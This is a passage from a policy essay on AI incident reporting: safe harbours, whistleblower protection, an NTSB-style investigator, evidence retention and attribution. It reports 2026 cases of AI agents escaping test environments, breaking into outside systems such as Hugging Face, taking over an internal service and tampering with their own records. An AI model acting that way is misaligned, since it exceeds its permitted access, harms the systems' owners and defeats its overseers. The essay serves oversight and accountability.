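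NASA's system and the action programmes mainly protect individuals, whereas a frontier developer reports as a company. The FAA's Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program is the closer parallel in aviation. Under it, an airline that discovers its own violation can avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and makes a fix that the FAA accepts.

That programme also produced the best-known example of abuse. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed required checks for fuselage cracks on 46 aircraft. It should have grounded the planes until it had inspected them, but it kept flying them for days with an FAA supervisor's knowledge. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million fine in 2008 and settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

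The disclosure programme's rules did not excuse Southwest, because the airline had not stopped the violation. The rules failed in practice because an official too close to the airline accepted its word. A penalty waiver for AI developers would run the same risk if the agency granting it had reasons to favour them. The Commerce Department's AI centre has that weakness because it reports informally to the White House, an arrangement that PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) also describes. NASA was suited to its role mainly because it had no such stake in the outcome.

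### What protection achieved in cybersecurity

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", such as the address an attack comes from or the software flaw it exploits. If a company follows the Act's procedures, which include removing irrelevant personal data, nobody can successfully sue it for sharing them. The Act also exempts the sharing from antitrust law and restricts what regulators can do with the information. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) states that the Act also shields defensive monitoring from wiretap and surveillance rules.

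The Act protects the sharing of information, but it does not protect a company from liability for the breach itself. A customer whose data a hacker stole can still sue the company over poor security.

The amount of sharing that followed was disappointing. The Department of Homeland Security built an automated exchange for indicators, and in 2020 its inspector general found that more organisations had joined but the information often lacked the context needed to act on it. A second review, in September 2024, found that the number of indicators shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022. The reasons included the loss of a large contributor and the lack of a plan for recruiting others.

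The legal protection did not change during those two years, so it can't explain the fall. It may have been necessary for the sharing that took place, but it was not sufficient. The figures leave out information that companies exchanged privately or through industry groups, which the Act also protects.

The Act fits AI incidents only partly. It would probably cover OpenAI telling other developers which flaw its agents had exploited. Applying it to an account of why on-call staff let a test continue would be a stretch, because that account describes the developer's judgement rather than a threat.

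The Act's future is uncertain. It was due to expire on 11 December 2026. Matishak (2026) reports in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* that the Act has already lapsed a handful of times in two years, and that on 8 December House leaders introduced a spending bill that would extend it to 19 March. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend it through 2035.

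The Trump administration also wants a renewal lasting several years. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, the outgoing chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, who insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). An AI law should avoid this dependence on renewal by stating that protection for a report continues even if the programme ends. A company deciding today whether to write something down needs to know whether it will still be protected if somebody sues it three years later.

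### The shield in the AI Incident Reporting Act

Rep. Moran's bill makes reporting compulsory but strongly limits how reports can be used. Under the U.S. House text, nobody may use a report in any civil, criminal or administrative proceeding against the developer that submitted it. Nor may anyone demand it in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over evidence. The same applies to material created "for the sole purpose of preparing or submitting" the report. Federal, state and local governments also may not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

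The bill still lets agencies use a report to deal with a risk to national security or public safety, and lets Commerce use it to enforce the reporting duty. The protection also doesn't affect liability for the incident itself if someone can establish it from "information obtained independently of the report".

Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computer systems after its developer's staff dismissed an alert, and the hospital sues. The hospital's lawyers can't see what the developer sent to Commerce, but they can question the engineers under oath and demand the agent's logs and the staff's messages about the alert, because the company created those records for its own purposes. The developer is still almost as exposed to a competent lawsuit, even though its report can't be used as evidence.

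This seems a good basic design. Much of its wording follows CIRCIA, the cyber reporting law that is not yet fully in effect. The design still has several weak points.

The word "independently" needs a definition. Suppose a state attorney general learns from a report that certain logs exist and then demands them. A strict court might exclude the logs, even though they are older than the report. In a related area, an appeals court set aside Oliver North's Iran-Contra convictions in 1990 because his earlier testimony to Congress, given under a promise that prosecutors would not use it, might have influenced witnesses at his trial. If judges read the bill that strictly, an early report could protect a developer from almost everything. Congress could prevent this by stating that ordinary business records count as independent evidence, regardless of what prompted the request for them.

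The ban on using reports "to regulate" a developer is also too broad. Suppose five reports showed the same dangerous flaw in how developers isolate their tests. Commerce could respond to an immediate risk, but a developer might challenge a permanent rule by arguing that the evidence for it came from the reports. The 2015 cybersecurity law is better because it allows shared information to inform new rules on cyber threats while still limiting its use against the company that supplied it.

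The legal protection covers reports to the Secretary of Commerce and material created solely to prepare them, but it would not cover a developer's warning to a victim such as Hugging Face or Services Australia. The developer's lawyers might therefore advise giving the Secretary a full account and the victim, who most needs the details, a vague one. Extending the protection to prompt warnings to victims would help. Victims could still sue, using their own records and the developer's.

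The penalty does not ensure that companies report candidly either. The bill's maximum of $2 million per violation is 0.4% of the $500 million annual revenue threshold at which California and New York treat a developer as large. Because violations are counted daily, withholding a report for months would be expensive. But if a company filed a vague report on time, an official would struggle to prove that it knew more unless they could compare the report with the logs.

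### From threats to leniency at the White House

In early October 2026, the administration preferred lawsuits to new rules as a way to keep AI safe. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) expected the policy to lead to fights over who pays. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that experts doubted whether existing law covers rogue agents. If lawsuits are the main way to enforce safety, a developer that frankly reports its own mistakes creates the best evidence against itself.

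The Super Intelligence Force then threatened the companies directly. Stan quotes its leaders as warning that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The warning followed Anthropic's own disclosures, so other companies could easily have concluded that disclosure would get them into trouble.

Five weeks later the Force took nearly the opposite approach. At a meeting on 12 November, its officials told agencies that their old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies from sharing important information. They suggested that agencies cap enforcement for the next 12 months or longer, according to an anonymous official cited in 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026). The article, from a Chinese financial news site, treats the suggestion as a reversal.

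Accounts of the meeting differ over who would benefit. The Chinese article describes an incentive for AI companies, while Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) describes protection for critical infrastructure providers that report attacks. Lenient treatment is much easier to justify for a bank attacked by an AI agent, which is a victim, than for the agent's developer, which may be at fault.

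A memo dated 7 December gave the idea a more official form. It instructs agencies to "immediately review" their cybersecurity incident policies and find lawful ways to encourage voluntary sharing, according to *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing* (Geller, 2026). *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months* (Stan, 2026) reports that the work should take place over the next 12 months and covers incidents companies have no duty to disclose. It adds that companies remain responsible for fixing the vulnerabilities they report. Individuals who report would benefit as well as companies, according to *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진* (정, 2026).

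The memo is useful, but a president can promise only what agencies control. Agencies can decide not to seek fines, but they can't stop a victim from suing or a state attorney general from enforcing state law, and a later administration could reverse the policy. The time limit is also a problem, because the government generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. A company that reports in 2027 under a 12-month cap would need a written assurance that the agency won't reopen the case in 2029.

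The memo also concerns cybersecurity, so it would suit a developer whose agent broke into another company's network. It may not cover the visa applications, which involved no intrusion.

### Whether protection becomes immunity

The main objection to safe harbours is that companies will use them to escape responsibility. A developer could report every incident, describe each one as an honest mistake and carry on as before. The public would then have given up its right to punish the developer and received only reports in return.

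Whether this happens depends on what the law protects. The schemes discussed so far differ a great deal:

| Scheme | Who gets protection | What they gain | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Individual aviation workers | No use of the report in FAA enforcement; no fine or suspension, on conditions | Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations; the violation can stay on record |
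| FAA voluntary disclosure | Airlines and other regulated companies | No fine for the disclosed violation | Penalties if the company doesn't stop and fix the violation |
| 2015 cybersecurity law | Companies that share threat data | No liability for the sharing | Liability for the breach |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Designated developers | No use of the report in court or enforcement | Liability proved from independent evidence |
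| December 2026 memo | Companies and individuals who volunteer cyber information | Whatever relief each agency adopts | Private lawsuits, state enforcement and the duty to fix flaws |

The objection is weak against a limit on use as long as other evidence survives, because the people harmed by an incident are then no worse off than if the developer had never written the report. They are often better off, since a report can lead the developer or the government to warn them. But if the developer deletes its logs and only the protected report remains, the limit gives the developer immunity in practice. A limit on use therefore needs to come with a duty to preserve evidence.

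GovAI recommends this combination. Kara's brief proposes piloting safe harbours to encourage early and candid reports. It also recommends that the law specify which data developers must keep, require independent investigation of serious events, and make developers plan fixes that someone then checks. Under those requirements, filing a report would not let a developer stay silent about everything else.

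Starting with pilots is sensible, because nobody has shown that fear of liability held back AI reports in 2026. OpenAI said it delayed in Australia because it wanted to finish investigating first. Anthropic publicly disclosed its intrusions without special protection. Companies may have had legal worries they didn't mention, and Anthropic's reluctance to give Congress its logs would be consistent with that. A pilot could test this by having an auditor compare protected reports with the underlying logs, to see whether protection made developers include more of what they knew.

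The objection is much stronger against penalty waivers. Waivers are workable in aviation partly because they cover an individual's honest mistakes that hurt nobody. A large company can do far more harm than one pilot, and it usually has several chances to prevent it. A waiver for AI developers should at least exclude serious harm, deliberate acts and failures to act on a known warning. By that standard, OpenAI might have qualified for a waiver for its first unexpected discovery of agents on the internet in May, but not for the breach in July.

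Aviation's five-year condition would also need to change. It makes sense for a pilot, who may make one reportable mistake in several years. A frontier developer runs agents millions of times, so a single finding against it could remove its incentive to report other incidents for the next five years. A better rule might deny the waiver only when a developer repeats a failure it has already reported and promised to fix.

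Lawmakers could also reward companies for reporting without excusing wrongdoing or limiting victims' rights. Besides liability safe harbours, *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes that developers pay a deposit and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Someone would still have to judge good faith, and the deposit would have to be very large to matter to a frontier developer.

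### Anonymity with a handful of developers

NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because the United States has more than 800,000 licensed pilots, many of whom fly the same kinds of aircraft into the same airports. But only six companies signed the White House accord. Readers would recognize OpenAI in an account of an agent that escaped a hacking test and broke into a platform for sharing models, even if NASA's analysts had removed every name.

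Removing more detail would protect the developer but make the report less useful. An engineer would learn almost nothing from "An agent bypassed a network control", which could describe dozens of events. A useful report would need to include which control it was and how the agent got past it, but competitors could then probably recognise whose system was involved. A central office could wait until it has similar reports from three companies and describe them together. That might work for common failures such as badly configured test environments, but it would delay warnings about rare and serious ones.

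An AI incident reporting system should therefore promise confidentiality rather than rely on anonymity. The receiving office would know who reported and could limit who else finds out, though outsiders might sometimes guess. Legal limits on how reports are used have to provide much of the protection that de-identification provides in aviation. These limits can stop a plaintiff from using the report, but they can't stop a newspaper from naming the company, so some fear of embarrassment will remain.

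Anonymity could still help with near misses and minor failures, which resemble one another more and attract less attention than major incidents. It matters most for individual employees, who may need to hide their identity from their employers.

### Employees who report

A company can report only what its managers know about and decide to send. If someone on the OpenAI team that saw the warning signs in May had thought managers were ignoring them, that person could not have reported the signs to a system that takes reports only from companies. NASA's system takes reports from the people who saw the event.

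California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Contracts and company policies may not forbid such disclosures. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to the person who made the report.

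SB 53's whistleblower protections have gaps similar to those in its definition of an incident. They cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team who notices something alarming may not be covered. The danger reported must also involve catastrophic risk unless the company has broken the law. An employee who reported the false police tip or the visa applications would probably have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law mainly protects people who report illegal acts, but much of what an incident system should collect is not illegal.

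Moran's bill has no clause protecting employees. It bars the use of a report against "the covered model developer" but doesn't mention the developer's staff. Read literally, it would let a prosecutor use a report against an engineer named in it. Employees who realised this might say less to the colleagues preparing the report. Congress could fix this by extending the protection to individuals, with an exception for deliberate wrongdoing.

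The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a separate federal proposal that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would do more for staff. It would prohibit retaliation against employees and contractors who report AI security weaknesses, legal violations or a failure to respond to a substantial danger, and it would prevent companies from using contracts to take that protection away. Airline workers have had similar protection since 2000. The protected channel in the draft Pentagon programme would cover only reports about military AI.

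Protection against retaliation matters more in AI than in aviation because confidentiality is much weaker. Perhaps a dozen people saw a particular test go wrong, so a manager who learns that someone reported it can narrow down who it was, even if the office that received the report never reveals a name. The law can give the employee a quick way to challenge a dismissal and require the company to show that it had a reason other than the report.

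## How an incident is investigated

Legal protection can persuade a developer or an employee to describe an event, but a report still contains only what its writer knew and chose to include. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach includes the advice on-call staff gave on 27 June but not their reasons. An investigator with legal powers could have asked them why they gave it. No American body has that job for AI. The usual model for such a body is the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

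### From the first call to the final report

The Board has about 400 staff and five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. It investigates civil aviation accidents and the more serious accidents in other kinds of transport. It cannot fine anyone, ground an aircraft or order a repair. Its investigation of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 followed the usual steps.

An airline must immediately notify the Board of an accident and of some serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. It must also preserve the wreckage, the recordings and its internal documents until the Board releases them. On 5 January 2024, a few minutes after Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of the side of the Boeing 737. The crew landed safely and nobody died.

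Board specialists take turns on call, so a "go team" can leave within hours. An investigator-in-charge runs the team and divides it into groups, each covering one subject, such as the aircraft's structure or the crew's performance. Two days after the accident, a schoolteacher in Portland found the missing panel in a back garden.

Investigators can enter property, test parts, question witnesses and issue subpoenas that a federal court will enforce. Their work takes priority over other agencies' investigations unless the attorney general concludes that a crime may have caused the accident, in which case the FBI takes the lead. But investigators can't recover evidence that no longer exists. The cockpit voice recorder on Flight 1282 kept only the latest two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time to save the recording of the accident. Boeing could not produce a record of who had removed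 the panel in its factory months earlier.

The Board's staff cannot know every aircraft as well as its maker does, so under the party system they invite organisations connected with the accident, such as the manufacturer and the airline, to contribute engineers. These engineers help establish the facts in groups that Board staff lead. Lawyers and insurers may not take part. Parties must also keep the investigation's information confidential. In June 2024, the Board cut off Boeing's access to that information after the company discussed the case with reporters.

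About a month after an accident, the Board usually publishes a preliminary report, which gives facts without deciding the cause. The preliminary report on Flight 1282 already included the most useful fact, that four bolts meant to hold the panel appeared to have been missing before it came off.

The analysis took much longer. Investigators interviewed factory workers, laboratory staff examined the panel, and the Board held a two-day public hearing in August 2024. The Board put the factual record in a public file called the docket. Parties may propose their own findings at this stage, but Board staff write the analysis.

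On 24 June 2025 the members voted in public on the probable cause, the Board's formal conclusion about why an accident happened. They looked beyond the missing bolts and found that Boeing had not given factory workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to remove and refit parts correctly, and that ineffective oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had contributed to the accident. They also made safety recommendations, which the recipients could decline.

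The investigation took about seventeen and a half months, within the Board's usual range of one to two years. Difficult cases can take much longer. Investigators needed four and a half years to explain the 1994 crash of USAir Flight 427.

### Separation from the regulator and the courts

The Board began in 1967 as part of the Department of Transportation, which also contains the FAA. Congress made it fully independent in 1975. If the FAA investigated crashes by itself, it would sometimes have to decide whether its own inspectors had failed, as the Board found they had in the Alaska case. The FAA takes part in every aviation investigation, but the law bars the department from helping decide the probable cause.

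Federal law also bars anyone from using the conclusions in the Board's report, though not the underlying facts, in a civil suit for damages. A passenger injured on Flight 1282 could use the investigators' factual reports but couldn't show a jury the finding about Boeing's training. The passenger's lawyers would have to prove that point themselves. Board members can therefore criticise a procedure without deciding who pays, and companies have somewhat less reason to dispute every sentence in a report.

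An AI law should copy this division. In the hypothetical hospital breach, the hospital could use the published timeline in court but would still have to prove that the developer was negligent. Moran's bill leaves the question open because it doesn't create an investigator.

### The parties' stake in the result

One weakness of the party system is that a manufacturer that helps to establish the facts may lose hundreds of millions of dollars because of them. In 2000 the RAND Corporation, a research institute that the Board had hired to review its methods, warned that the parties most likely to assist an investigation were also the most likely to be defendants in the lawsuits that followed. It recommended that the Board draw more on universities and other outside experts. Victims' families cannot be parties to the investigation.

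The Board answers that nobody else has the necessary technical knowledge, and that its own staff control the work. Parties do not write the analysis, and several parties with opposing interests can check one another. The USAir investigation partly supports this defence. Boeing argued that the pilots had probably moved the rudder the wrong way. The Board relied heavily on Boeing's data but concluded that the rudder had most likely moved opposite to the pilots' command because a valve jammed.

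Conflicting interests among the parties are a weaker safeguard in AI investigations than in aviation. In aviation, a manufacturer would often prefer to blame the pilots, while the pilots' union would prefer to blame the aircraft. When a frontier developer tests its own agent on its own network, one company designed the system, operated it, monitored it and kept the records, so no other party knows enough to contradict it. An investigator of AI incidents would need to make the victim a party to the investigation where possible, and hire outside researchers to challenge the developer's engineers.

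### The same steps for an AI agent

The table applies the Board's steps to the hypothetical hospital breach, in which an agent escapes a test and deletes treatment schedules.

| Step | Air accident | Hospital breach |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | The airline calls the Board and preserves the wreckage | The developer and the hospital notify the investigator and suspend automatic deletion of logs |
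| Launch | A team travels to the site | Investigators copy records held by the developer, the hospital and any cloud provider |
| Evidence powers | Subpoenas, inspections and tests of parts | The same, plus supervised access to the model |
| Parties | Manufacturer, airline, unions and FAA | Developer, hospital and any firm that built the test |
| Preliminary report | Facts, after about 30 days | Which control failed and how, so that other developers can check their own |
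| Analysis | Laboratory work, interviews and hearings | Reconstruction of the agent's steps, experiments on the model and interviews with staff |
| Probable cause | Members vote in public | Members explain both the agent's actions and the company's failure to stop them |
| Recommendations | To manufacturers, airlines and the FAA | To developers, test builders and agencies |

Investigators of AI incidents could often work faster than the Board, because they have no wreckage to recover and the main evidence is already digital. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach 36 days after its first statement. An outside team would probably take longer because it would first have to learn the company's systems. Six months still seems a reasonable target for most cases, since a report that took two years would describe models the developer had already replaced.

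Determining the cause is harder. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University told NIST's May workshop that an AI failure can depend closely on the setting in which people use the system and can arise at many points, such as a data update or retraining. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) adds that it is difficult to work back from a system's visible behavior to the reason for it.

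An investigator shouldn't accept "the model was misaligned" as a probable cause, for the same reason the Board did not accept "the bolts were missing". In the Hugging Face case, the causes would probably include training that made the models very persistent, test tasks that were impossible, a route to the internet, and OpenAI's decision to resume testing two days after agents had taken over an internal service. An outside investigator could also find that Anthropic's intrusions were partly an operational failure and partly an alignment failure.

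### The evidence

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations keep at least the prompts sent to a model, its outputs, its calls to tools and the queries it sends to retrieval systems, which look up documents. Those records can establish most of what an agent did. Investigators who want to know why it happened, and why nobody stopped it, need a longer list:

- the full transcript of each run, including any written reasoning and messages from other agents;
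- the prompts, including standing instructions that the user never sees;
- the agent's tools, passwords and permissions at the time;
- network and server logs that the agent could not alter;
- the exact model version, with its weights and settings;
- the scaffolding and a copy of the test environment;
- training records, such as the tasks the model practised on and what earned a reward;
- monitoring records, including who saw each alert and what they decided.

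Separate network logs matter because an AI agent, unlike an aircraft with a flight recorder, can tamper with its own records, as METR found in the Hugging Face case.

The fifth practice in the October guidance, "Collect, Retain, and Analyze Evidence", covers the tamper-resistant logs and root-cause analysis that Hoefer summarised. The guide builds on NIST's general incident response standard, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, by Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues. That standard calls on responders to establish the root cause, record their own actions during the investigation, and preserve the integrity and origin of the data they collect.

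That is good practice, but the standard assumes an ordinary computer system. Japan's AI Safety Institute argues that existing frameworks do not deal adequately with AI systems because nobody can observe the reasons for their decisions. NIST seems to agree that more work is needed, as its November bulletin on the May workshop lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future activity. An organisation that follows the guide also investigates itself.

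A law that specified which data developers must preserve, as GovAI recommends, would also have to specify how long they must keep it. One benchmark is the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. Another is CISA's proposed rule under CIRCIA, which would require companies to keep data about a reported incident for two years after their last report.

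Six months is too short a time to keep records of agent runs. Anthropic found its January intrusion only in August, so a company that deleted records after six months could have destroyed the evidence before anyone looked for it. A sensible law would require developers to keep records of all agent runs for at least a year. It would also require a developer that suspects an incident to keep all relevant records until the investigator allows their deletion; a similar rule already applies to airlines.

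The transcripts would be fairly cheap to store. If each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched took up one megabyte, storing them all at about two cents per gigabyte per month would cost roughly $10,000 a month. Copies of test environments are much larger, so the law could require those only after an alert.

Privacy is a better objection to a retention law, because transcripts from commercial products contain customers' medical questions and business secrets, and some customers pay for a service that keeps no record. The law could start with the developer's own tests and internal use, and cover a customer's records only after something has gone wrong.

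### Why rerunning a model may not reproduce the event

An investigator who reruns the same model with the same prompt may not be able to reproduce the incident. Microsoft warns that a prompt that produces harmful output today may produce something different tomorrow, because the root cause "is not a line of code" but a probability distribution.

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one partly at random. One different word early on can lead an agent to try a different command, get a different reply and take a different route, so rerunning the agent may not reproduce the incident. Runs can differ even with the random choice turned off, because computer chips round numbers slightly differently depending on what else they are processing, and the rounding can occasionally change a word. Conditions outside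 the model can also change between runs. For example, a website's owner may fix a flaw, a password may expire, or the other agents in the test may send different messages.

Rare behaviour is therefore expensive to study. If an agent takes a harmful route once in 1,000 runs, investigators need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If each long run costs $100 in computing, the total is $300,000. The investigators also have to use a simulated hospital instead of a real one, and a model may behave differently when its surroundings look artificial.

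But repeated runs can directly test whether a condition contributed to an incident, which crash investigators can rarely do. Investigators can load the recorded transcript up to the step before the agent broke out, run the model from there many times, then change one condition and repeat the runs. Suppose the agent breaks out in 300 of 1,000 runs with the original prompt, and in five of 1,000 when the prompt states that the network is real. That would be strong evidence that the prompt contributed. OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it tested its models with ChatGPT's instructions and software.

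Such experiments are valid only if they use the version of the model that caused the incident. Each time developers deploy a model, they can record a cryptographic hash of its weights, a short code that changes if the file changes. The investigator can then check that the company has supplied the right version and not a later, better-behaved one.

### Attributing an action to an agent

Hugging Face could not tell whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI found the stolen credentials. If it had not, investigators might have spent months looking for a criminal gang.

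GovAI recommends requiring more reliable attribution of agents. For example, each agent could attach a signed identifier to its requests, much as an aircraft broadcasts a code. This works for well-behaved agents and would have helped the State Department notice 20 unusual visa applications. It is much less useful after an escape, because the agent may be using a stolen account or a computer that does not add the identifier.

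A reverse lookup might work better for those cases. The victim would give a central office the times, network addresses and files involved in an intrusion, and each frontier developer would have a few days to search its logs for a match. Because the search relies on developers' records, the agent would not need to identify itself. The search would not find an agent running an open-weight model on a private machine, but it could quickly rule the large developers in or out.

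The second part of attribution is determining whether a person told the agent to do what it did. Prompts and account records usually settle this, which is another reason to preserve them. If an attacker instructed the agent through prompt injection, the FBI should probably lead the investigation.

Misidentifying the source of an intrusion could be dangerous when it seems to come from abroad. *The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* proposes that governments use a technical channel, set up in advance, to exchange limited evidence before anyone makes a public accusation. If Hugging Face had been a defence contractor, officials might have suspected a foreign state for the four days before OpenAI got in touch.

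### Which events should trigger an outside investigation

GovAI would require independent investigations of "sufficiently serious incidents and near misses". The difficulty is where to set the threshold, because nobody could properly investigate every escape from a test environment. Many researchers at the frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of these escapes may have happened over the summer, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

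Some proposals would also miss the important cases because they apply only after deployment, while most of the known incidents of 2026 began in tests or inside the developer's own operations. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025), for example, would treat frontier AI development as "security-critical", alongside aviation and civilian nuclear power, and create a legally mandated post-deployment incident regime.

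A workable law could make an outside investigation automatic when an AI incident does any of the following:

- contributes to a death or serious injury;
- gives an agent uninstructed access to non-public data on an outsider's live systems, or disrupts those systems;
- leaves a developer unable to shut an agent down or account for copies of its weights;
- involves an agent falsifying records or disabling monitoring to hide a significant action.

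The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches would qualify for investigation, as would Claude's entry into a company database. The visa applications and the police tip would not, and the developer's own report seems enough for those. Judging by the public cases, the list would have led to perhaps six to ten investigations in 2026, and investigators could have combined some of them.

The investigator should also be free to examine a few near misses of its own choosing, because a developer would seldom volunteer and a political office might spare a company it liked. The takeover of OpenAI's internal service on 5 July would have been a good candidate.

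### Skills, computing and access

Investigating an agent takes at least three kinds of expertise. Security specialists trace what happened on the network, machine learning researchers design the experiments, and human factors specialists find out why staff ignored an alarm. CyberScoop reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too much on a few little-known non-profits, such as METR and Redwood Research, instead of established incident response firms.

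The criticism is only partly fair. OpenAI also hired CrowdStrike, one of the most established security firms, and few such firms have much experience of experiments on frontier models. A good team would include both an established security firm and people with that experience. The larger problem is that the developer chose the investigators and agreed what they would see. GovAI observes that this year's voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited.

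The volume of data is another obstacle. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models in tests, because there is too much data for people to read. Investigators would also have to use AI, preferably a model from a different developer, and check samples by hand. Sampling can't rule out rare incidents, though. Anthropic's automated first pass cleared about 472 million transcripts. If a team read 3,000 of those at random and found nothing, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 1,000 contained an incident, but that could still be almost 472,000 transcripts.

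Each copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, so it seems safer for investigators to work on the developer's computers than to test a copy in a government laboratory. They would still choose the experiments themselves and record every run. The law should make the developer supply the computing power, because a $300,000 experiment is trivial for a frontier developer but would use up 3% of the annual budget of the Commerce Department's AI centre.

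### Trade secrets and classified material

Developers will object that investigators would learn their training methods. Aircraft makers raise the same objection with the NTSB. Its staff can obtain trade secrets, and the law limits how the Board may release them. The Board can publish a trade secret to protect health and safety, but it normally has to notify the company first and let it comment or argue for a deletion. The Board then decides whether to delete the material.

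For most AI incidents, the facts that are useful to other developers can be shared without revealing valuable secrets. For example, other developers need to know that an agent reached the internet through a particular kind of internal server, but they don't need the training recipe. Competitors still should not be parties to each other's investigations, because a party's engineers see much more than the public does.

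*The first 72 hours after a frontier AI incident* reasonably proposes sharing information that could help someone repeat an exploit only with people who need it for their work and have suitable security. Officials would have to name the specific risk that justifies secrecy and review the decision later. A software flaw, for example, may need to stay secret, but only until the vendor fixes it.

Incidents on classified systems need separate treatment. The NTSB does not normally investigate crashes of military aircraft. After a serious crash, the US Air Force runs two investigations, a confidential one to improve safety and another to produce a public report. The Pentagon could do the same when an AI agent fails on a classified network. If the model is also sold to the public, the civilian investigator should receive at least the facts about the model, since it could behave the same way in a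 hospital.

### A new board or an existing agency

Well before the incidents of 2026, CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommended an independent board to investigate the root causes of significant AI incidents and make recommendations based on evidence. Dixon and Frase drew on transport, where investigative boards' findings feed into safety measures, and expected the AI board's findings to help developers, policymakers and the public.

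DiMolfetta (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, that members of Congress from both parties had proposed such a board. A new board would need a law of its own and the power to compel evidence, which the earlier Cyber Safety Review Board lacked when it reviewed major cyber incidents.

An existing agency could start sooner than a new board and would cost less. It might also have the power to act on its findings. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, for example, investigates crashes linked to Tesla's Autopilot and can order a recall, whereas a board like the NTSB can only recommend one. A board with six to ten cases a year might also struggle to keep good researchers, because frontier developers would want to hire them.

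Among existing agencies, the Commerce Department's AI centre is the natural candidate to investigate incidents. But its staff test some models before release, so they could be investigating an incident that their own tests had failed to predict. Congress removed the same conflict from aviation when it separated the National Transportation Safety Board from the regulator.

The centre's recent history makes this worse. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to the same report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited both men to help run the centre six months earlier.

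The Associated Press article on the centre's informal reporting to the White House, which ABC News carried on 8 November, relied on two anonymous former government officials. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In April, its new director lost the job within days of being hired.

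The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. In a statement, it cited the Super Intelligence Force and the report on risks that Trump had commissioned from science advisers, and promised continued American leadership. It did not say who would decide what the centre may publish. More money would help the centre test models, but would not make it a credible investigator of companies that the White House is courting or threatening.

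OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for stronger public institutions that can evaluate models before release and "support independent assessments". An independent assessment of a company's safeguards differs from an accident investigation, but a company that accepts such assessments will find it harder to argue that an investigation would expose too many secrets.

The strongest option is probably a small independent board that borrows technical staff from the centre and hires outside specialists for each case. Borrowed staff would answer to the board's investigator-in-charge, and anyone who had tested the model would not work on the case. The board would need its own subpoena power, a protected budget and the right to publish without White House approval. It could adopt methods from the NTSB, which has some relevant experience from investigating crashes of partly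 automated cars.

Even a separate board would have limited protection from politics. The law allows a president to remove an NTSB member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, yet in May 2025 Trump removed the Board's vice chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. Fixed terms and seats for both parties make interference slower and more visible, but they can't prevent it. A requirement to publish the factual record on a set date would add some protection, because outsiders could compare the board's conclusions with the evidence.

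## What public findings add to private disclosure

An outside investigator could establish exactly why an agent escaped and then send the result only to the developer and a few officials. Neither an engineer at another lab nor a hospital deciding whether to buy the agent would learn anything from it. But a full public account can help attackers and expose secrets, so a reporting law has to specify how much to publish, when, and who decides.

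### Five levels of openness

| Level | Who can learn | What they can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential report to government | Officials in the receiving agency and anyone they share it with | The report against other reports, and against the logs if the law gives officials access | Everything, from everyone else |
| Exchange among developers | Engineers at the member companies | Whether their own systems have the same weakness | Everything, from victims, non-members and usually officials |
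| Anonymised official summary | Anyone | Very little, because readers can't tell which event a sentence describes | Names, dates and most technical detail |
| Company publication | Anyone | Only the claims that victims or outside researchers can compare with their own records | Whatever the company leaves out, often without readers noticing |
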